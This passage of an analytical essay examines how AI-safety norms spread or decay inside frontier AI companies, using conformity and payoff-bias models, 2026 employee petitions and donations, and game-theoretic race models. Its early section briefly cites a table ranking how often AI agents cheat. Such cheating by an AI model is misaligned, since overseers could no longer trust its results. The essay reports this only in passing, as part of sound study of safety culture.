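A star's departure could weaken or strengthen a safety norm. If an admired researcher was the main reason colleagues tested carefully, they may become less careful when she leaves, but if she thought testing was a waste of time, cautious colleagues may find it easier to speak up. However, the study measured research topics rather than standards of conduct. A researcher who resigns from an AI company, unlike one who dies, can also still influence former colleagues, as Coxon did within days of leaving.

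### What earns status in AI

The covariance formula does not specify what gives a person weight. In machine learning, it has long been performance. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) examined 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, published in 2008–09 and 2018–19, and recorded which qualities each paper presented as merits. Performance was emphasised in 96% of the papers, and most also stressed qualities such as efficiency and novelty. Only 15% explained how the project met a need in society, and 1% discussed possible harms.

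These papers describe an earlier period, before chatbots and most of today's safety teams existed. A paper about a faster algorithm may also have little reason to discuss harm. Still, many current research leaders at frontier developers made their names in those years with work of this kind.

Being first on a benchmark, a standard test of ability, still brings attention. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, according to the test's makers, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). It did so with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, and scored 70.3% with the standard set-up. Such results are public, easy to rank and available on the day of release. Few safety results are all three, though Gray Swan's table of how often agents cheat comes close. Nuclear operators have also long ranked one another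 on safety.

In 2026 AI companies also competed for a much older kind of prestige by solving famous mathematical problems. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says the company took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with a researcher at Anthropic, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. Also in September, 25 Fields Medal winners objected to the contest in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), arguing that solving such problems is only a proxy for the understanding mathematicians want. Safety tests have the same weakness, since a team can win admiration for a good score without making its model any safer.

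Pay shows whose skills companies value most, and it can add to those people's standing. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition for talent in 2025 pushed pay packages for the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies need these researchers to extend what models can do, and a recruit who wants such a career will naturally study how they work. Whether this helps or harms a safety norm depends on what else these researchers do, because being good at training models doesn't make a person careless.

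### How safety work gained respect

Safety research once did little to advance a career in machine learning. In 2015 Andrew Ng, one of the field's best-known researchers, compared worrying about hostile AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. A student who heard this from him could easily conclude that serious researchers worked on other problems.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) made the subject easier to respect. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues wrote it while most of them worked at Google or OpenAI. It described accidents as problems that other researchers could run experiments on, such as how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase because nobody had told it not to. A year later, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train a system from people's judgments of its behaviour. Companies later used a version of this method to make chatbots helpful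 and polite, so a technique from safety research became part of a very successful product.

Opinion in the field moved in the same direction. In surveys by AI Impacts, the share of researchers who wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022. This increase is limited evidence of respect for safety work, because a person can support more safety research in general and still think less of a colleague who chooses it.

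Famous scientists then lent their prestige to the subject. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it too. But Yann LeCun, who shared the award with Hinton and Bengio, dismissed such fears, so people inclined to follow the field's most eminent researchers could find one on either side. Brand and colleagues' evidence suggests that people might also have questioned whether winning a prize for work on neural networks made someone an expert on catastrophic risks.

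Respect for safety research doesn't automatically extend to cautious practices. A scientist can become famous for explaining what happens inside a model without ever delaying a release. A colleague who runs the same tests for dangerous abilities on every new model may get little credit unless she finds something alarming. If recruits copy the famous scientist, more of them will write safety papers, but the number who insist on finishing the tests before a release may not change.

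### What elite researchers achieved in 2026

Some of the most admired researchers have nevertheless used their position to push for caution. Curi describes a small group at OpenAI and other leading companies who challenged executives in public and influenced company policy. Top researchers are scarce and rivals would hire them, so employers have reason to keep them happy. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and accept regulation if they want to retain the best researchers.

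Curi links three changes at OpenAI to this pressure:

- Greg Brockman, the company's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised.
- The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois.
- At the last moment, it also backed a California bill on independent audits.

Researchers also complicated Anthropic's attempt to reach a deal with the Pentagon, according to Curi, and employees of several companies signed public letters and a petition.

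It is hard to tell how much the researchers contributed. Much of the account rests on unnamed sources, and the employees who say they changed OpenAI's policy have an interest in believing it. An OpenAI spokesperson said the speed of its own technical progress drives its positions. Sources close to the companies also told Curi that executives were responding to a political backlash and to greater scrutiny of safety incidents. If executives already expected regulation, they may have preferred to help write it. Any of these pressures could have led to the same decisions in the same months.

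The examples also mostly concern politics. Supporting an audit bill commits a company to less than holding back a finished model does, and Curi reports no case in which researchers forced a developer to hold one back. OpenAI's dismissal of the three safety researchers suggests that prestige protects some people better than others, whether or not they mishandled information. A company can replace someone who coordinates with outside evaluators more easily than one of the few people who know how to train its next model.

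The same bargaining power could also work against caution. A star researcher who finds safety reviews tiresome can threaten to join a competitor with fewer of them, and rivalry over speed makes that threat more credible. The power also may not last, because as AI agents take over more research, companies may need their elite researchers less and will then have less reason to listen to them about safety.

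### How auditors lost status at Arthur Andersen

At the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, status moved away from the people who upheld a professional norm. Andersen founded the firm in Chicago in 1913. According to a story the firm told recruits for decades, the head of a railway soon demanded that he approve accounts that understated the company's expenses. Andersen replied that there was not enough money in Chicago to make him do it. He lost the client, which later went bankrupt. The story taught young auditors to admire those who refused such demands.

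From the 1950s the firm also built a large business advising companies on computers and management. Arthur Wyatt, a former Andersen partner, wrote in *Accounting Professionalism: They Just Don't Get It!* (2004) that this kind of work led the leaders of large accounting firms to value revenue growth above professional judgment, and that people who brought in business rose faster than those who knew the accounting rules best. Barbara Ley Toffler, who had run an ethics consulting practice at Andersen, described something similar in *Final Accounting* (2003).

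A shift like this can destroy a norm without changing anyone's mind at first. Suppose a firm has equal numbers of technical experts and salespeople, and 80% of the experts and 40% of the salespeople would refuse to sign misleading accounts, which is 60% of the whole firm. One round of copying raises that share to 70% if people are three times as likely to copy an expert as a salesperson, but lowers it to 50% if they are three times as likely to copy a salesperson as an expert.

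By 2000 the energy company Enron was paying Andersen $25 million a year for its audit and $27 million for other services. Carl Bass, an Andersen partner who advised colleagues on difficult accounting questions, objected to some of Enron's methods. Andersen removed him from Enron matters in March 2001 after Enron complained. Enron collapsed that December. A jury convicted Andersen in 2002 of obstructing justice by destroying documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had nearly ceased to exist.

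Wyatt and Toffler both wrote after the collapse, and hindsight may have made every earlier change look like a cause. Other large accounting firms also sold consulting and survived. Competition for audits had grown fiercer since the 1970s, when the profession gave up its bans on advertising and competitive bidding, so auditors had reasons to please clients even where salespeople had not gained prestige.

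At Andersen, people gained influence by bringing in revenue, whereas elite researchers at frontier AI developers have it through rare technical skill, and some of them want more caution. But these developers now earn billions from customers, and the people who win those customers may gain standing as Andersen's salespeople did. The change would probably show up in promotions before it appeared in any written policy. Junior staff notice whether an engineer who delayed a launch over a bad test result is promoted as fast as one who shipped on time.

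## Conformity, silence and tipping points

Prestige matters most where a few people stand out. Where nobody does, newcomers tend to copy the majority, so whether they follow safety norms depends largely on whether most of their colleagues already do, or appear to.

### How conformity protects a majority

Boyd and Richerson gave conformist bias its standard formula in their 1985 book. Suppose that everyone in a group looks at three random colleagues before deciding whether to follow a norm. If all three agree, the person does as they do. If two of the three hold the norm, the person adopts it with probability 2/3 + *D*/3. If only one does, the probability is 1/3 − *D*/3. When *D* is 0, people copy at random, and when *D* is 1, they always side with the majority of the three. Adding up the possibilities gives the share holding the norm after one round of copying:

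*p′* = *p* + *Dp*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1)

The last factor, 2*p* − 1, is positive when more than half the group holds the norm and negative when less than half does. Conformity therefore enlarges a majority and shrinks a minority. At *D* = 1, a norm that starts at 60% reaches 80% after three rounds and 97% after five. One that starts at 40% falls to 20% and 3% over the same intervals.

Conformity works the same way for good and bad practices. If most of a team finishes its safety tests, the few who don't come to do the same, and if most of the team cuts them short, the few who finish gradually stop. According to *Cultural group selection and the design of REDD+*, which concerns forest conservation in Pemba, conformity can even sustain a burdensome practice after it has stopped being worthwhile, but only if the practice is already common.

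A norm can also lose because its supporters disagree about how to follow it. *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity* extends the model to several competing practices. With three role models, the practice that is most common at the start takes over the group. Suppose 30% of a team test for a month, 30% test for a week and 40% skip the test. Most of the team tests, but if people treat these as three separate practices, the whole team ends up skipping the test. A company that agrees on one standard procedure avoids this problem.

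### How large an intake a norm can survive

Hiring works against conformity because it keeps adding people who haven't yet learned the norm. Suppose that after each round of copying, recruits join and make up a share *m* of the enlarged group, and none of them holds the norm.

1. Copying changes the share of holders to *p* + *Dp*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1). The intake then multiplies that by 1 − *m*.
2. The norm holds steady if this brings the share back to where it began: *p* = (1 − *m*)[*p* + *Dp*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1)].
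3. Dividing both sides by *p*(1 − *m*) and subtracting 1 gives *m*/(1 − *m*) = *D*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1).
4. The product (1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1) is largest at *p* = 3/4, where it equals 1/4 × 1/2, or 0.125. A steady share therefore exists only if *m*/(1 − *m*) is at most 0.125*D*, which means

*m* ≤ 0.125*D* / (1 + 0.125*D*)

The limit is about 11% at full conformity and 6% at *D* = 0.5.

Even an intake below the limit makes a norm more fragile. With *D* = 1 and an intake of 10%, the equation in step 3 has two solutions, 83% and 67%. A norm that starts above 67% settles at 83%, and one that starts below 67% dies out. So a norm that 65% of the staff hold would die out, even though it would have spread to everyone without hiring.

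Above the limit, the decline starts slowly and then speeds up. If 90% of a group hold the norm, *D* is 1 and each intake is 15%, the share takes seven rounds to fall to 61%, but only six more to fall to 10%. Slower hiring wouldn't rescue the norm by then, because the few who still held it would be under pressure to conform to the majority.

Recruits have more time to learn if colleagues influence them several times before the next intake. Repeating the copying step raises the limit:

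| Rounds of copying between intakes | Largest intake at *D* = 0.5 | Largest intake at *D* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 11% |
| 2 | 11% | 20% |
| 4 | 21% | 34% |
| 10 | 39% | 48% |

However many rounds there are, the limit stays below 50%, because a larger intake would leave the holders in a minority.

At Anthropic's recent rate of growth, each month's recruits make up about 8% of the staff. If no recruits arrived with the norm and there were one round of copying a month, the norm would survive only if *D* were at least 0.69. With two rounds a month, *D* = 0.5 would be enough. But some recruits surely arrive with the norm. If half of them do, the norm can keep its majority with one round a month as long as each month's recruits make up less than *D*/(2 + *D*) of the staff. That limit is 33% at full conformity and 20% at *D* = 0.5, both well above 8%.

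Nobody has measured *D* in an AI company, and doing so would be difficult. Researchers often test for conformity by looking for an S-shaped curve, in which people copy large majorities disproportionately often. *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures* (Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2016) reports simulations in which the same curve appears even when individuals have no conformist bias. So a company couldn't tell how strongly its employees conform just by watching a practice spread through its teams.

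Studies of migrants offer some evidence on how far newcomers adapt. *Migration, acculturation, and the maintenance of between-group cultural variation* (Mesoudi, 2018) reviews several and finds that people who migrate as adults or older teenagers rarely adopt all the values of their new country, though their children often move much of the way towards them. In one American study, 13 of 26 attitudes shifted at least halfway towards local views between the first generation and the second. A recruit to an AI company is more like a first-generation migrant, so veterans shouldn't expect to change her basic beliefs about risk. They may have more success with her working habits, since migrants adapt much faster in some respects than in others.

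In Mesoudi's models, even a little conformity keeps groups different despite steady migration. But conformity is less effective at this when people learn mainly from others like themselves. A company that fills a new team entirely with recruits creates that situation, and the team may settle on its own standard.

### How a minority overturns a convention

Existing members of a group can also overturn its norms. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, tested this in ten online groups of 20 to 30 people. Players in changing pairs each typed a name for a pictured face, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they didn't. No name was better than any other, but each group soon settled on one. The researchers then sent in confederates who always used a different name, whatever their partners did.

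Most of a group switched names once the confederates made up about a quarter of it, but the old name survived when there were fewer. The switch happened even when the researchers doubled or tripled the reward for agreement. In standard economic theory, a change needs the support of 51% of a group, according to Atlas of Science's *The 25 percent tipping point for social change*.

The intake formula helps explain why a minority can be enough. People who refuse to adopt a norm have the same effect as a constant intake of recruits who lack it, because in both cases a fixed share of the group never holds it. At full conformity, the formula gives a critical minority of 11% with one round of copying, 20% with two and 28% with three. Players in the experiment could remember many earlier partners, which is rather like having several rounds of copying, so a threshold of about a quarter is plausible.

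Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied groups that stay stuck in a harmful norm. Members of 20-person groups chose between two options and faced a penalty if they didn't match a partner. Over time, more members came to prefer the option their group wasn't using, but each had to weigh the benefit of switching against the penalty for not matching.

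A simplified version shows how the tipping point arises. Suppose the new option is worth *b* more to everyone, and failing to match a random partner costs *c*. Switching then pays once the share of people who have already switched exceeds

(1 − *b*/*c*) / 2

If the penalty for standing out is twice the benefit of the new option, the tipping point is 25%. If the penalty is five times the benefit, the tipping point is 40%. If the penalty is smaller than the benefit, people switch without waiting for anyone else.

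In 96% of cases, a threshold model of this kind correctly predicted whether a group would abandon the old norm. When players could set the penalty for nonconformity themselves, they set it too high, and harmful norms persisted. Most groups abandoned these norms when the researchers helped members reach a common understanding of what they would gain from changing. The first players to change tended to be more tolerant of risk and to dislike conformity more than the others did.

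These thresholds don't transfer directly to AI companies. The names in Centola's experiment were equally good, whereas skipping a safety test saves time and money, so a minority that wants to skip tests starts with an advantage. The confederates never wavered, but real employees want promotions and get tired of arguing. Players saw their partners' choices at once, while staff at one company can't see most of the testing at another. Nobody in the experiments could order the group to change, as a chief executive can. It still seems that a persistent minority can matter long before it wins a majority, and this applies just as much to a quarter of the staff who always push to ship early.

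### When social influence fails to spread a change

Policymakers sometimes hope to persuade a few people directly and reach the others through social influence. Charles Efferson, Sonja Vogt and Ernst Fehr examined this idea in *The Promise and the Peril of Using Social Influence to Reverse Harmful Traditions* (2020), using models based on campaigns against female genital cutting. They found that the indirect effect on others can range from indispensable to irrelevant, even when everyone is inclined to conform.

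The main reason is that people differ in how much persuasion they need. A campaign that starts with the most willing people wins them over easily, but the people left are more resistant, and a few converts may not be enough to move them. Efferson and his colleagues found it more reliable to approach a representative cross-section. They also warned that influence may not spread into a group that treats the old practice as part of its identity.

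A voluntary safety workshop at an AI company probably attracts staff who are already careful. By this argument, the company would do better to include sceptical product engineers from the start, especially those who consider speed part of being good at their jobs.

Attitudes to fairness also affect whether a norm spreads. According to *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* (2021), the same intervention can tip a group, do little or produce a backlash. Tipping is more likely when the new behaviour requires little sacrifice and people dislike taking advantage of others who make an effort. It is less likely when they mainly resent making an effort while others don't. A researcher who delays her project for testing while a rival team publishes first has good reason to feel that resentment.

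### What silence hides

People can only conform to what they see others do or hear them say. If everyone keeps quiet, a group may follow a practice that most of its members privately reject, each believing that the rest support it. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. It arises when people misrepresent what they want because of social pressure, which the economist Timur Kuran called preference falsification in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995).

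Kuran argued that this is why apparently stable arrangements can collapse without warning, as the communist governments of Eastern Europe did in 1989. Suppose ten researchers all have doubts about a launch. One will speak up regardless of what the others do. Two will speak once two colleagues have, and the other seven will wait until three, four, five and so on, up to nine, have spoken. The first researcher speaks, nobody follows, and management concludes that only one person is worried.

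Now suppose that one of the two who were waiting for two colleagues to speak needs only one. She follows the first speaker, which is enough for the third, and eventually all ten speak, though their private doubts are almost the same as before. A single public act can therefore move many people or nobody, depending on small differences that outsiders can't see. The theory explains such cascades much better afterwards than it predicts them, a weakness Kuran himself acknowledged.

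Correcting people's beliefs about what others think can change their behavior. In *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), the economists Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott surveyed young married men in Saudi Arabia. Most privately thought women should be free to work outside the home, but underestimated how many other men agreed. When the researchers told a random half the true figure, the share who signed their wives up for a job-matching service rose from 23% to 32%.

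Silence at an AI company can just as easily hide doubts about safety practices. Staff may privately consider a safety test pointless but run it because they think their colleagues believe in it. If they found out that their colleagues doubted it too, they might soon drop the test.

### The endorsements of Coxon's warning

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that many AI executives and senior researchers phrase things carefully for the press, "but I hear the same people express fear privately".

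Two senior colleagues soon backed him, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%. He believed the company was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that the more senior employees are, the more concerned they tend to be.

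The posts are good evidence of what Hubinger and Marks believe, but weaker evidence of what everyone else believes, since both men work on safety and Marks was giving his impression of his colleagues. The belief wasn't new. Nolan points out that in a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the typical respondent put the chance of humanity disastrously losing control of AI at 10%. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asks why Coxon's warning spread when so many similar ones hadn't. One possible reason is that people still working at the company confirmed it, which made it harder to dismiss as one unhappy employee's view.

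Hubinger and Marks also stayed in their jobs. Marks explained that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and the fear of less responsible competitors. A junior colleague reading these posts might conclude that it is acceptable to voice fear of a catastrophe. She might equally conclude that people with that fear keep building, which is the lesson that bears on her own work.

### The petition

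Six weeks earlier, employees of several frontier developers had published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The statement had 1,134 signatories on 28 July, according to a copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*), and 1,324 five days later (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

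Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes an early count by employer, which uses headcounts from LinkedIn and is therefore approximate:

| Employer | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Some signatories hoped for the effect Kuran's theory describes. John Schulman, now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, thought coordination would become possible once people at every company could see that the others also wanted to slow down.

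But many signatories didn't want to slow down, at least not yet. Peter Wildeford, a policy researcher who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In comments on the list, one Anthropic employee saw nothing to lose from slowing down collectively, while another didn't think the current pace was dangerous. Mowshowitz approves of the ambiguous wording because it allowed people with different views to sign. However, the ambiguity means that the total measures only how many people accept the mildest reading.

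The differences between companies are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's higher share may mean that its staff worry more, or only that signing took less courage there, since Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and several co-founders signed and the company endorsed the statement. By contrast, more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees had signed a letter in February supporting Anthropic's limits on military uses of AI while the Pentagon was negotiating with their own employers, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026).

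About 90% of Anthropic's staff didn't sign the statement, but they didn't necessarily disagree with it. Some may never have seen it, and others may avoid petitions. Of the 1,134 people on the first list, 267 (almost a quarter) were anonymous, even though their leaders supported the statement. They may have feared online abuse more than they feared their employers.

Publication doesn't seem to have set off a cascade of signatures. The total rose by 17% in the first five days, and Nolan still put it at "more than 1,300" in September. Perhaps most people who agreed had already signed, or perhaps the others saw no point in adding their names once the statement had made the news.

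### The donations

Employees can show that their views are sincere by donating money. By July 2026, seven OpenAI employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, which supports candidates who favour stricter safety rules, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026). The group opposes Leading the Future, a political network to which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million. American law makes such donations public, so the employees were openly opposing one of the most powerful people at their company.

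A donation is stronger evidence of conviction than a signature, but very few people donated. Seven employees are less than 0.1% of OpenAI's staff, and one of them, the research engineer Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, gave $200,000 of the total. Two other donors, Jason Wolfe and Julie Steele, had also signed the petition, as had Coxon and Hubinger, so adding up the public acts of 2026 would count some people more than once.

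Donations at Anthropic reveal less about private belief. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that Anthropic workers gave in line with their executives, so we can't tell whether they gave out of conviction or conformity.

OpenAI employees who had stayed quiet then received two conflicting signals within days of each other. Brockman's withdrawal from a second donation, reported in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026), suggested that open opposition could work. The dismissal of the three safety researchers, whatever the reason for it, may have convinced some of their colleagues that speaking up was riskier than they had thought.

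### Doubts about unreleased models

In November, more than two dozen people described the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI to Axios. According to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), they said many employees no longer believe the companies' strongest models can be safely released. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want to stop training new models altogether. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks are. OpenAI replied that it has adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic replied that it may hold back even when doing so is costly.

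This episode bears more directly on a safety norm than the other three, because these employees doubt whether particular models are fit for release. It is also the hardest to check. The sources are anonymous, some of the people Mills spoke to work elsewhere, and worried employees have more reason than contented ones to talk to a journalist. Two dozen people would be less than 0.2% of the two companies' combined staff. When the sources say "many", they could mean most of the researchers who have used the models or a few dozen of them.

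The report may still change what staff believe about each other. An engineer who had kept her doubts to herself could learn from it that many colleagues share them. She wouldn't learn which colleagues, so she would still have to take a risk to find an ally on her own team. Among people who share the doubts, some want to delay a release, some want to keep the model for internal use and others want to stop training. They could outnumber those who want to carry on as before and still lose, as the careful majority does when it splits between a week and a month of testing.

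An anonymous survey could measure hidden disagreement much better than any of these public acts. Employees would say whether they think a model should be held back until it passes its tests, then estimate what share of their colleagues agree. A large gap between actual and estimated agreement would reveal pluralistic ignorance. No frontier developer is known to have published such a survey. Publishing one would be risky, because the results could also show that fewer employees believe in the tests than everyone had assumed.

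## Competition between companies and between researchers

A norm that most people sincerely support can still die out if those who ignore it keep winning. Payoff bias, the tendency to copy whoever does best, is enough to cause this. If a developer shortens its safety tests, releases first and takes its rivals' customers, the rivals may copy whatever they think explains its success. This can happen even if the rivals don't want less safety and the developer didn't mean to set an example.

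Modellers often describe such copying with one formula. Someone with payoff *f*₁ looks at someone with payoff *f*₂ and adopts their practice with probability

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*β*(*f*₂ − *f*₁)))

where *β* measures how much success counts. If *β* is 0, people might as well toss a coin. If *β* is 1, they copy someone two points ahead 88% of the time and someone two points behind 12% of the time.

People who learn this way can overlook the risk of rare disasters. Suppose ten developers skip a test, and each has a 5% chance of a disaster in any year. In about six years out of ten, none of them has a disaster, and anyone comparing results sees only the time they saved. Payoff bias can also spread caution, but only after an accident, for instance if customers then leave the company that had it.

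### When unsafe development spreads

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, built a model of a race between AI developers in which payoff bias decides which practices survive. Two developers need to complete *W* rounds of work to win a prize *B*, and they share a smaller benefit *b* from their products in every round. A safe developer pays a cost *c* each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one pays nothing and moves at a speed *s* greater than 1, but with probability *p*ᵣ it suffers a disaster and loses everything. (Developers that are unsafe only some of the time run a proportionally smaller risk.)

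Suppose the prize is close and far larger than the earnings along the way. The table gives each developer's average payoff per round as a share of *B*/*W*, with *s* = 1.5 and a 60% risk of disaster.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 0.50 | 0 |
| Developer is unsafe | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Two safe developers split the prize and get 0.50 each per round. An unsafe developer facing a safe one wins the whole prize in two thirds of the time, which is worth 1.5 per round, but it has only a 40% chance of keeping the prize, so it gets 0.60 on average. Unsafe development yields more whatever the rival does, yet two unsafe developers get only 0.30 each, less than if both had been safe.

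Two conditions determine when this trap arises:

1. Both developers are better off if both are safe when 1/2 > (1 − *p*ᵣ)*s*/2, or *p*ᵣ > 1 − 1/*s*.
2. Copying favours safety when a safe developer earns more than an unsafe one against an even mix of rivals. This requires 1/2 + 0 > (1 − *p*ᵣ)(*s* + *s*/2), or *p*ᵣ > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If the risk lies between these two values, unsafe development spreads even though everyone would prefer safe development. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone. Safe development spreads by itself when the risk is above this range. When the risk is lower, unsafe development spreads and developers are better off for it, because they collect the prize sooner at a tolerable risk.

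| Speed of unsafe development (*s*) | Dilemma zone |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% to 70% |
| 1.5 | 33% to 78% |
| 2 | 50% to 83% |
| 3 | 67% to 89% |

The zone is widest when cutting corners saves little time. In a winner-take-all race, even a 10% gain in speed decides who wins, so developers will take enormous risks to get it.

Near the top of the zone, a developer's best choice still depends on what it expects its rival to do. At *s* = 1.5 and a risk above 67%, a developer that is sure its rival will be safe does better to be safe too. But copying favours unsafe development until the risk reaches 78%, because a safe developer does so badly against an unsafe one. Between 67% and 78%, reliable evidence that a rival is testing could be enough to keep both companies careful.

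A risk of 33% is far too high a level at which to start worrying, because the payoffs leave out the public. Adding the public to the model lowers the threshold. If a disaster harms outsiders *H* times as much as it harms the developer, developers and the public together are better off with safety once *p*ᵣ exceeds (1 − 1/*s*)/(1 + *H*). At *s* = 1.5, that is 3% if *H* is 10 and 0.3% if *H* is 100. The developers' incentives don't change, so the dilemma zone now runs from 3% or less up to 78%.

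The number of competitors also matters. Han and colleagues found that when more than two teams are in a close race, the zone grows and the range in which safety spreads by itself disappears. One unsafe team is enough to beat all the careful ones, and a larger field is more likely to include an unsafe team.

If the prize is a long way off, developers care mainly about what they earn in each round, so their choice depends heavily on whether customers discover unsafe work and refuse to buy the product. With *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and a 50% chance of discovery, safe development is favored at every level of risk. When the risk is below 33%, this is too cautious, because the developers would jointly earn more by skipping the precautions. If the prize is close, discovery hardly matters, because a few lost sales are small compared with the prize.

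Frontier developers have features of both kinds of race. They already earn billions from their products, and customers could punish an unsafe one. But many of their staff expect AI that builds better AI to make the leader impossible to overtake, which would make the prize close and huge. Fortune reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called racing towards such systems risky and favoured voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for all companies. Someone in the dilemma zone would want these measures, though a company might also endorse them to improve its reputation.

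### When some developers have more influence

In the original model, every developer competes with every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead placed developers in networks, where each competed with its neighbours and copied them. A regular grid, where everyone had the same number of neighbours, made almost no difference. Networks with a few highly connected developers and many poorly connected ones had much less unsafe development in the dilemma zone, but still some.

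In a close race, highly connected players tended towards safety and others copied them. When the researchers made a few of these players permanently safe, unsafe development fell sharply. If the prize was distant, doing this to just the best-connected player, 0.1% of the population, was usually enough to make everyone safe.

The well-connected players were influential largely because they played more games and so collected more payoffs. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each player's total by its number of neighbours, most of the improvement disappeared. This weakens the case that one prominent, careful company could change an industry. The handful of frontier developers all compete with each other, which is closer to the original model, and having more rivals doesn't make a company richer.

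### An experiment with a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of this race for money. They recruited 471 participants online and analysed data from 338. Each participant ran a company that raced against another participant's. In every round, both chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

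Whoever had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development. For a winner who had chosen it in every round, the chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

| Maximum risk | Participants analysed | Unsafe choices from the second round on |
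|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

The results supported neither of the two main predictions the researchers had registered before collecting data: that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their appetite for risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, would affect how often they chose unsafe development. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how participants behaved. In a simple comparison, that group played unsafely significantly more often, but it also differed in make-up, with 69% of its members from South Africa, against 23% of the 60% group. In regressions that adjusted for such differences, the level of risk had no statistically clear effect.

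The finding in the title comes from analyses the researchers had not planned. The clearest pattern was that players tended to follow their rival. Among players who had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high after a rival's unsafe move as after a safe one. A player with a 50% chance of choosing unsafe development after a rival's safe move would have about a 65% chance after an unsafe one. In the type of regression the researchers had registered, this effect was smaller and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.057).

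The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker. When both players had just played safe, the one behind was more likely to turn unsafe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two full regressions (*p* = 0.048 and 0.113). Among players who had just made an unsafe move, the estimates suggested that those behind were slightly less likely to make another. Players who began with an unsafe choice also tended to make more of them later, though this was only marginally significant in the full analysis.

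Some of this behaviour may come from the rules of the game. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who are always safe earn 59 units each. A player who makes one unsafe move against a safe rival wins outright with only a 10% chance of a setback, and can expect about 99 units. This may help explain why so many people took the chance even at the highest risk. Losers could not suffer a setback, so a player who was behind could move unsafely at no risk unless they caught up. In reality, a company in third place can cause a disaster without ever taking the lead.

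Researchers can draw hypotheses about AI companies from the experiment, but they can't use it to estimate how companies behave. The players were individuals with a few pounds at stake and no customers or regulators, and an accident hurt only the player who caused it. They also saw their rival's choice after every round, whereas a developer often has to guess how carefully another tests. The idea that caution depends on what rivals do is worth testing on real records, for example by checking whether companies shorten their safety testing after a competitor's launch.

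### How careful researchers lose out

Competition between individuals can wear down a standard even when no company races another. In *The natural selection of bad science* (2016), Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath simulated 100 scientific laboratories that competed to publish:

1. Each laboratory has a level of effort between 1 and 100. More effort means fewer false results, but also fewer studies.
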